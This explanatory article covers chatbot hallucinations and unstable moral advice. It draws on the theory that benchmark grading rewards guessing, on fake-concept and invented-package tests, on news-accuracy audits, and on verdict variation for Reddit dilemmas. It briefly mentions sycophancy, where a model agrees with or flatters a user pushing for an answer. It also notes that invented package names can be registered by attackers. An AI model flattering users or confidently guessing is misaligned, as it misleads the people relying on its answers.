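# False facts and inconsistent moral advice from chatbots, and how users come to rely on them

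## Chatbots as sources of facts and moral advice

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Today's chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on language models, programs that companies train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People ask chatbots for facts, such as what a research paper found or what a lab result means, and for advice, including advice about right and wrong. A chatbot's answer to a factual question may contain a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or that its source does not support. Its answers to moral questions may show moral inconsistency, meaning different verdicts on cases with no morally relevant difference.

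In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026), a researcher who writes a newsletter about AI, describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarize a paper that Illingworth and Kirsten Jack wrote in 2018. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of what poems reveal about their writers' views of environmental change. The poems came from workshops with people with mental health needs in Manchester and with refugees and people seeking asylum in Bristol. The study did not look at memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. The summary also had the wrong year. Illingworth doubts that anyone else could have spotted the invented finding from the summary alone, because it was written as confidently as an abstract and a precise percentage makes a claim seem checked.

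In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported that ChatGPT had given inconsistent moral advice, arguing both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, although each answer looked like considered advice when read alone.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The chatbot's software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the software picks a special token that marks the end. Writing t₁, t₂ and so on for the tokens, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

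P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

Many recent models write out a stretch of working before the answer, and they produce that working in the same way.

A chatbot writes by repeatedly computing how likely each possible continuation is, and no step in that loop checks whether a sentence is true. Much of the output is right because training makes many true statements probable. But when a summary reaches the words "poetry boosts memory by", a percentage is a likely continuation whether or not anyone measured one.

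Repeated answers differ because the software usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and does not always take the likeliest. This is sampling. The model gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a setting T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

When the temperature T is close to zero, nearly all the probability falls on the top-scoring token and the answers hardly vary. A higher T spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. Suppose a model asked a moral question opens with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. Two people who ask the same question then have a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) of getting opposite openings. The model is likely to continue with reasons that support its opening, so each person gets a fluent, one-sided case and no hint that the opposite answer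 was also likely.

With web search, the software sends a query to a search engine and adds passages from the results to the model's input before it answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model can then use information about events after its training, and the user gets links to open. The model still generates the answer token by token, and the answer can go beyond the passages. Illingworth's tools have almost stopped inventing references, but Illingworth now finds a subtler error, summaries that overstate real sources. They turn a correlation into a cause, or present as a key finding something that the researchers had listed as a limitation. This is one person's experience, but a working link does not rule out such errors. On a moral question, search can add other people's arguments, but these seldom settle it.

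### Who asks, and for what

About half of US adults (49%) use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Roughly a quarter of adults use one every day, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's written report on the same survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Looking things up is by far the most common of the uses below.

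| Use of chatbots, February 2026 | Share of all US adults | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |

These figures leave out a lot of exposure to generated text. Pew Research Center found that 60% of all adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% are not sure if they do. So some people who never open a chatbot still get answers that a language model wrote.

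Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults for Pew in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. The figure was 20% in a February survey, but that survey covered only "medical advice", while the June one also included uses such as making sense of lab results, so the difference isn't evidence of growth. A quarter of adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. A wrong answer about whether to go can keep someone from seeing a doctor, who would be the person most likely to correct it. Among those who use chatbots for health, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. These ratings reflect users' impressions, though, and a reader who didn't know Illingworth's paper might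 well have found that summary helpful too.

Worldwide figures are larger and less certain. OpenAI said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users. By early December it claimed more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. The count may include some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that a 2025 study by OpenAI staff and academics counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person with two accounts or two devices could appear twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

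It is much harder to establish how many people ask for moral advice. Pew's list of uses doesn't include it, and "emotional support or advice" covers plenty that is not moral. The best evidence is about who asks. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in two studies in March and September 2025. Participants rated how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, from "never" to "once a day or more", and did the same for other sources of advice. Those who prayed and attended services more often also turned to chatbots more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. The link is modest and accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people. A survey taken at one moment also cannot establish that religion causes people to ask.

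A general habit of seeking moral advice from many sources likely explains the largest part of the link, and the belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions explains a smaller part. This affects the risk because people with the general habit have other advice to compare with a chatbot's, while those who see the chatbot as an authority may feel less need to compare. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that people who ask for advice follow it.

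### Trust, reliance and checking

Asking a chatbot a question, trusting it and following its answer are separate things. Trust is the attitude that the system is dependable, while reliance is the behavior of letting an answer shape a belief or a decision. Someone who says chatbots are untrustworthy may still paste an answer into a report just before a deadline, and someone who admires them may ignore a particular answer. Overreliance means relying on a wrong answer. Appropriate reliance is a more demanding standard than avoiding overreliance, because it requires following right answers as well as rejecting wrong ones. A user who rejects every answer never overrelies but loses all the correct ones. A warning that makes people warier of all answers can therefore reduce overreliance without making anyone better at telling good answers from bad.

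*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) divides a user's response to a chatbot's answer into skepticism, verification and reliance. The review concerns chatbots that companies, hospitals, schools and public bodies offer to the people they serve, but the division applies to any chatbot. It defines skepticism as recognizing that an answer may be inaccurate or may need verification. Verification is checking the answer against one or more other sources, and the review separates the attempt from its success, since a person can look something up and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects the user's decision. None of these guarantees the next, so a user can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or drop it without having found anything wrong.

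They also distinguish two sources of skepticism. Users may doubt a response because it is implausible, contradicts itself or clashes with what they already know. Users may also doubt it because they know that a certain kind of content, such as numbers or citations, tends to be wrong. Illingworth's doubt came from a clash with prior knowledge, and checking took no effort because Illingworth already knew what the paper contained. A reader without that knowledge would have needed to know that percentages in AI summaries should be checked, and to have the patience to open the paper.

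Researchers have measured these steps unevenly. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies. All of them examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine skepticism. If a warning label leads participants to follow fewer wrong answers, researchers who record only the final choices cannot tell whether participants doubted those answers, looked them up, or took less advice of any kind. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because more doubt is of little use to people who have no practical way to check the answers.

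### From an error to an action

A wrong answer that nobody believes does little damage, and so does one that somebody believes and never uses. The risk that an answer is wrong and that a user acts on it is a product of three probabilities:

P(error acted on) = P(error) × P(accepted, given error) × P(acted on, given accepted)

"Accepted" here means that the user lets the answer stand, with or without private doubts. The last term refers to wrong answers that users have accepted. For illustration, if 5% of answers are wrong, users accept 70% of the wrong ones, and they act on half of those they accept, then the wrong answers they act on make up 5% × 70% × 50% = 1.75% of all answers, or 175 out of 10,000.

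Halving any one term halves the result if the others stay the same, but they may not. Illingworth observes that as mistakes become rarer, people stop looking for them. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate in the example from 5% to 2.5%, but users now accept 90% of wrong answers instead of 70%. The result is then 1.125%, which is still an improvement, but it would have been 0.875% if users had not changed their behavior. The formula also counts a wrong publication year and a wrong diagnosis as one error each, so it measures how often errors get through but not how much harm each one does.

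Researchers can estimate how often a chatbot gets facts wrong by comparing its answers with a source, such as a paper, a statute or a train timetable. They can't measure errors in moral advice this way, because informed people disagree about questions such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and no record exists to check the answers against. They can instead test whether the chatbot's advice is consistent. They often report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the wording or the way of asking changes.

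Inconsistent answers can reveal error. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer, and a model gives one verdict 60% of the time and the opposite 40% of the time, then at least 40% of its answers are wrong, whichever verdict is correct. If the question has no right answer, the objection is that chance or phrasing has decided what advice a person gets, even though the advice comes with reasons. Consistency doesn't show that advice is good, since a model that gave the same terrible advice every time would have a flip rate of zero.

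Inconsistency is also much easier for a researcher to see than for a user. Users can look up a doubtful fact, though this takes time. But they usually ask about a moral problem only once, read one well-argued answer, and have no reason to suspect that the same question might have produced the opposite advice.

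## Why chatbots state false things, and how often

The loop that writes a chatbot's answer contains no check for truth, which partly explains why chatbots state false things. Companies first train a model on text (pretraining), then train it further to improve its answers (post-training), and false statements survive both stages. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical account of how errors arise during pretraining, and argue that the way developers grade models makes the errors persist through post-training. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, works at Georgia Tech.

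In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

### Writing a true statement and recognizing one

The mathematical part relates generating text to a classification problem that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. They divide all the plausible statements on a topic into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The problem is to label each item in a test as valid or invalid, where half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random.

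Any language model can do this labeling, because it gives a probability to every statement. Label a statement "valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "invalid" if it isn't. A model that rarely writes false statements must keep most of its probability on valid ones, and that would also make it a good labeler. So where labeling is hard, false output has to follow. The exact relation is:

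error rate ≥ 2 × (labeling error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is the chance that a statement the model generates is false. The last term, δ, measures calibration at a single threshold, 1/|E|. It is the gap between the share of training text to which the model gives a probability above the threshold and the share of its own output above the threshold.

The proof is short. Call statements above the threshold likely and the rest unlikely. The labeler can go wrong in two ways.

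- It accepts likely errors. Each error makes up 1/|E| of the false half of the test, and the model generates each likely error more often than that. So the share of errors it accepts is no larger than the rate at which the model generates likely errors.
- It rejects unlikely valid statements. The share it rejects equals the share of training text that is unlikely, which is within δ of the share of the model's own output that is unlikely. Part of that output consists of unlikely errors. The rest is valid and adds up to at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| such statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

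The two shares add up to at most the model's error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ. Their sum is also twice the labeling error rate, because each share covers half of the test. The model's error rate is therefore at least twice the labeling error rate, minus |V|/|E|, minus δ.

For a fact such as a birthday, both subtracted terms are small. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. δ is small because a model that gave its likely statements too much or too little probability overall could fit the training text better by scaling those probabilities down or up, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

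The derivation assumes that the training text contains no false statements. Real training text contains many, and models repeat some of them, so actual error rates should be higher than this lower bound.

### Facts that appear only once

Some kinds of facts are harder to label than others. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from other words, but birthdays don't, so a model can only guess at a birthday that wasn't in its training text. Suppose the training text covers the birthdays behind 80% of the questions. For the other 20%, the model can't tell the right date from a random one, so it mislabels half of those items, or 10% of the whole test. Doubling that gives an error rate of about 20%.

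Nobody can directly count the birthdays missing from a training set, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. The share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. If five of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has about a 5% chance of being a new species. Kalai and colleagues apply this to training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

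The number of birthdays that appear only once matters because it indicates how many never appeared at all. The estimate would therefore stand even if a model memorized all of the birthdays that appeared once.

The formal version holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears just once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a million examples and s at 20%, the third term subtracts 11.8 percentage points, so the guaranteed floor is under 8% even before subtracting δ. With a billion examples, it subtracts only half a point. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate close to s, so nobody could prove a much higher floor.

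Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier form of this result. That version covered statements but not questions, and did not let a model answer "I don't know".

Chatbots can also state false things because they work through a question badly, even when they aren't missing any facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either two or three each time, though the right answer is one. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes single letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its working, spells the word letter by letter and gets it right. Better working fixed this error without new information, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as a stranger's birthday.

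### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know something, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing instead. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

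Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first leaves the other 30 blank, while the second guesses at all 30 and gets six right. On a test that counts only correct answers, the second scores 76 and the first scores 70, although the second has made 24 false statements and the first has made none. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score will therefore choose the one that guesses.

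Kalai and colleagues propose writing a confidence threshold t into the instructions of each test question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's best answer has a probability c of being right, the expected score from giving it is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when the model's confidence, c, is greater than the threshold, t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper lists 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 60% confident, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. Under ordinary grading, the same answer has an expected score of +0.6.

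| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

They want the benchmarks that companies already compete on to use this scoring. Special hallucination tests exist, but a model that gains a little on one of them by abstaining scores lower on all the other benchmarks.

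Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives. They didn't train models under the two kinds of grading and compare them, so they left it to other researchers to test whether the change would work.

### What happens when wrong answers cost points

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) first tested 11 leading models of the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The instructions allowed each model to abstain and set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong, whatever the penalty. With 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of 100 for a wrong one, a model that is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% averages −9.1 points per question, while abstaining every time would score zero.

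So stating a penalty for errors in the instructions does little to stop a model from guessing if its training rewarded guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard competition mathematics, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for errors, and repeated the training with different penalties.

| Penalty during training | Right | Wrong |
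|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% |

For every 100 problems, the mild penalty removed about five wrong answers and only one right one. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed only three or four more wrong answers but roughly 25 more right ones, because by then the model was abstaining on 34% of the problems. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything. Mohamadi and colleagues saw the same kind of trade-off on medical questions, including a set that the model had not trained on.

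*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) studies giving models a small reward for saying "I don't know" instead of penalizing them for errors. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

These results support the claim that grading affects how much models guess, but they give less support to one part of the proposal. Kalai and colleagues hoped that a single model could do best at every threshold if the instructions stated the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by varying the penalty and stating it each time. The model became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it did not match models that were each trained for a single penalty. A company may therefore have to choose how cautious to make its chatbot before it knows whether a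 user wants a film recommendation or a drug dose.

### Disputes over the explanation

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that grading encourages guessing, but argues that basic limits on what models can learn and compute guarantee some hallucination, and that bad incentives only add more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper of the same name, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The paper gives the example of a program with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, which would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

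That is true, but few people would want to use the program. By the inequality above, a model with no errors needs a large δ, so it no longer matches the text it learned from. A chatbot can avoid any particular false statement by declining to answer, but one that answers a wide range of questions with incomplete knowledge will get some wrong. The two sides differ less than they appear to, since in practice the dispute is about how many right answers people will give up to avoid a wrong one.

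The proofs also rest on assumptions that real facts only partly satisfy. *Innovation* (2026) finds that one version of the 2023 result's lower bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough relative to the pool of plausible statements left out of it. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by adding an assumption about how probabilities spread over unseen facts. The 2025 theorem has a correction that shrinks as the data grow, but the theorem assumes that every answer is random and independent of the others. Birthdays nearly fit that assumption, but the year of someone's doctorate doesn't, because a model can narrow it down from the rest of the person's career. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect errors on obscure facts that follow no pattern, but it doesn't precisely predict how often a chatbot errs overall.

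Another explanation is that models make poor use of information they already have. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They mixed answerable questions with ones that had no known answer or whose supporting text was missing. Just before the first word of each reply, they measured the margin between the scores of two tokens, the top one that would begin an answer and the top one that would begin an admission of ignorance. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. The models' internal states were therefore a fairly good indication of whether a question was answerable, but the margin still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

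Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in earlier layers pushed toward answering, and components in later layers pushed against it, often too weakly. A small add-on program that read the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points better than the models at deciding when to abstain, and it made fewer needless abstentions.

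This complicates the idea that a model cannot tell true from false. But these unanswerable questions differ from a question about an obscure birthday, which has an answer the model never saw. The finding also fits well with the argument about grading, since training that doesn't reward abstaining does not teach a model to act on such a warning.

### Scores without web search

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is one of the few widely followed benchmarks that already penalizes wrong answers. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. It tests recall, so the models answer without web search. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reports three measures:

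- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Declining to answer costs nothing.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model declined.

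Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. The difference, 79 − 67 = 12%, is the share of questions it answers wrongly. Out of 1,000 questions, Fable gets about 790 right and 120 wrong, and it declines or gives a partial answer on the remaining 90. It therefore answers wrongly on 120 of the 210 questions it doesn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 57%.

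One chatbot with a 57% hallucination rate gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions on a hard test. The 57% is the share of wrong answers among only the responses that were not correct, which include refusals to answer. People who hear the figure may mistakenly conclude that most of what the chatbot says is false. When Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, so the 12% probably overstates the error rate on the things people usually ask.

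Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gives wrong answers to fewer than 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy. But it also gives fewer right answers than Fable 5.2, which has an accuracy of 79%. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Since Argon scores no higher than that and makes so few errors, its accuracy can be at most about 65%.

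Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each wrong answer loses one point, Fable scores higher. With the penalty of 3 from the earlier example, Fable would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, while Argon would score about 61 if its accuracy were 65%. A model can have a low hallucination rate without much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%.

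When Argon does not get a question right, it avoids a flatly wrong answer 96% of the time. This result also updates the finding that leading models almost never abstain.

### Questions about things that don't exist

Another way to test whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge is to ask it about something that doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, recombined pieces of real names and technical terms into 62,411 plausible fakes, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any answer that treats one of the fakes as real counts as a hallucination. When asked where the Delta crash took place, Google's Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York, and gave an alternative name for the disaster.

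Jung and Gonen tested 23 models:

- Six on the full set: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B.
- Eight more general models on parts of it: four other sizes of Qwen 3 (1.7B, 4B, 14B and 32B), Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B v0.1.
- Two reasoning models: GPT-OSS 20B and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1.
- Three specialized models: BioMistral 7B and MedGemma 4B for medicine, and SaulLM 7B for law.
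- Four of Google's commercial models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash.

On the full set, hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The rates varied greatly with the wording of the question, as these results for invented technical terms show.

| Model | Hallucinates when asked if the term exists | Hallucinates when asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
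| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always identifies an invented term as fake when the question raises that possibility. When the question assumes the term is real, the model explains it in about four cases out of ten. This looks like the pattern Nguyen and colleagues found, in which a model has the relevant information and answers anyway. The difference matters for ordinary users because they seldom ask whether something exists before asking what it is.

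Larger and more specialized models weren't reliably better. Llama 3.3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, about twice the rate of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. MedGemma did far better on medical terms than the general model it builds on, while BioMistral and SaulLM did worse than theirs. Some of the best results may reflect general caution, because the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common, real ones. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 replies that declined to answer and found that 17% still made false claims about related topics.

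Although few people will ask a chatbot about an invented concept such as entermolecule chemistry, the results matter because models treated rare real concepts much as they treated invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare concepts and 0.31 with those for common ones. This fits the theory's prediction that errors are more common for facts that the training text seldom mentions. The models tested did not include the strongest current chatbots, so the percentages are weak evidence about those.

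### Invented software packages

Programmers usually install some ready-made code, called packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a chatbot writes code, it names the packages to install, and some of those packages do not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 responses from five models to about 40,000 programming questions and checked the package names against the live registries in November 2026.

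| Model | Invented packages, share of mentions | Responses with at least one | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The ranking depends on the denominator here too. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest per response, mainly because it returned no usable code for nearly a third of the questions. Churilov ran it at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, so the results may not reflect its best performance.

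The questions came from a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, so the results can be compared over time. In 2024, 5.2% of the packages in commercial models' output did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, now has a rate similar to the commercial models. The lowest rate among commercial models has barely changed, from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo to 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Models became much better at programming over those two years, so greater ability does not seem to remove this kind of error by itself.

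An invented package can do more harm than a wrong date, because an attacker can register the name and fill the package with malicious code. All five models invented the same 104 names, so one registration could catch users of several chatbots. This seems uncommon so far, as real packages appeared under about 1% of the invented names within six months. However, at least 23 names the models suggested had belonged to malware packages that the registries removed.

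Churilov also had to correct earlier versions of the study, which had used outdated package lists and counted some correct code as hallucinated. The corrections lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth.

### News and false claims, with web search

Web search should help most on topics a model learned little about in training. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often recognized that a concept was invented after a search for it found nothing. But Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search turns up no clear answer, ordinary grading still rewards a model for making one up. Search also exposes a chatbot to falsehoods circulating online.

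The largest study of chatbots and news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public media organizations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW (2025), they asked the chatbots questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" and reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

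AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the assistants' answers. That figure covers more than false statements. Many of the issues involved sourcing, and 31% of answers had missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other chatbot, largely because of its sourcing.

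The 20% is not comparable with Fable's 12% wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, because a news answer may contain a dozen claims and one bad claim counts against the whole answer, while each AA-Omniscience question has a single answer. The EBU found some improvement since the BBC's own study in February 2025, although the two studies' results are not directly comparable. All four companies have replaced their models since then, so the figures describe chatbots as they were in 2025.

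More recent tests focus on false claims that are already spreading, a harder task than ordinary news questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten such claims in January 2026. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. The rate had been 35% in an August 2025 audit. NewsGuard explained that chatbots had often declined to answer a year earlier, but by 2025 they answered every question, and more of their answers were false.

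NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found better results. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026, and put them to popular chatbots and search engines. NPR judged that the chatbots did surprisingly well. Each of the three tests used different claims, so together they don't reliably show a steady improvement.

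In the same month, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave false information about fake images, wars and quarrels in the royal family. Some models got claims wrong before Full Fact had published a fact check, when there may have been little accurate material to find. Models also got claims wrong after a fact check was online.

Full Fact has also begun testing everyday civic questions, which are closer to how most people use a chatbot. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects.

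The errors were subtler. Chatbots gave old figures as current ones or missed a change in policy. Several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A person in Scotland who gets the English rule has little reason to suspect it, because the rule is real and probably has a real source. In a handful of cases, chatbots also gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

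## Why moral advice changes between askings

When Full Fact's staff got conflicting answers to a civic question, they could look up which one was right. Moral advice can't be checked that way, so researchers study what makes it change. Random sampling can produce different verdicts on an identical question. The verdict can also change with the wording of the story, including who tells it, and with the format of the reply, such as a one-word label or a paragraph of advice. If the user pushes for a particular answer, the model may give it because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user whatever the merits.

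In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured most of these effects on the same material. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts date from January to March 2025, which made it less likely that the models had trained on them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each dispute. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or reply that they needed more information. All four models now have successors.

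### Asking the same question again

To measure the effect of chance alone, van Nuenen and Sachdeva put 200 unedited dilemmas to each model 15 times, at a temperature of 0.4. They summarized the spread of verdicts on each dilemma as its normalized entropy:

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

K is the number of possible verdicts, here five, and pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. Suppose 12 of the 15 answers blame the narrator and three blame the other party. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is 0.50 in natural logarithms, and dividing by log 5 (1.61) gives about 0.31. If those shares held for everyone who asked, two people with the same dilemma would get different verdicts 32% of the time.

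Most dilemmas were far more stable than that. The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude, 0.093 for Qwen and 0.157 for DeepSeek. Even DeepSeek's average is close to the value for a 14-to-1 split. When the researchers ran all the dilemmas three times, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time on 96.1% of them, and DeepSeek did so on 86.6%.

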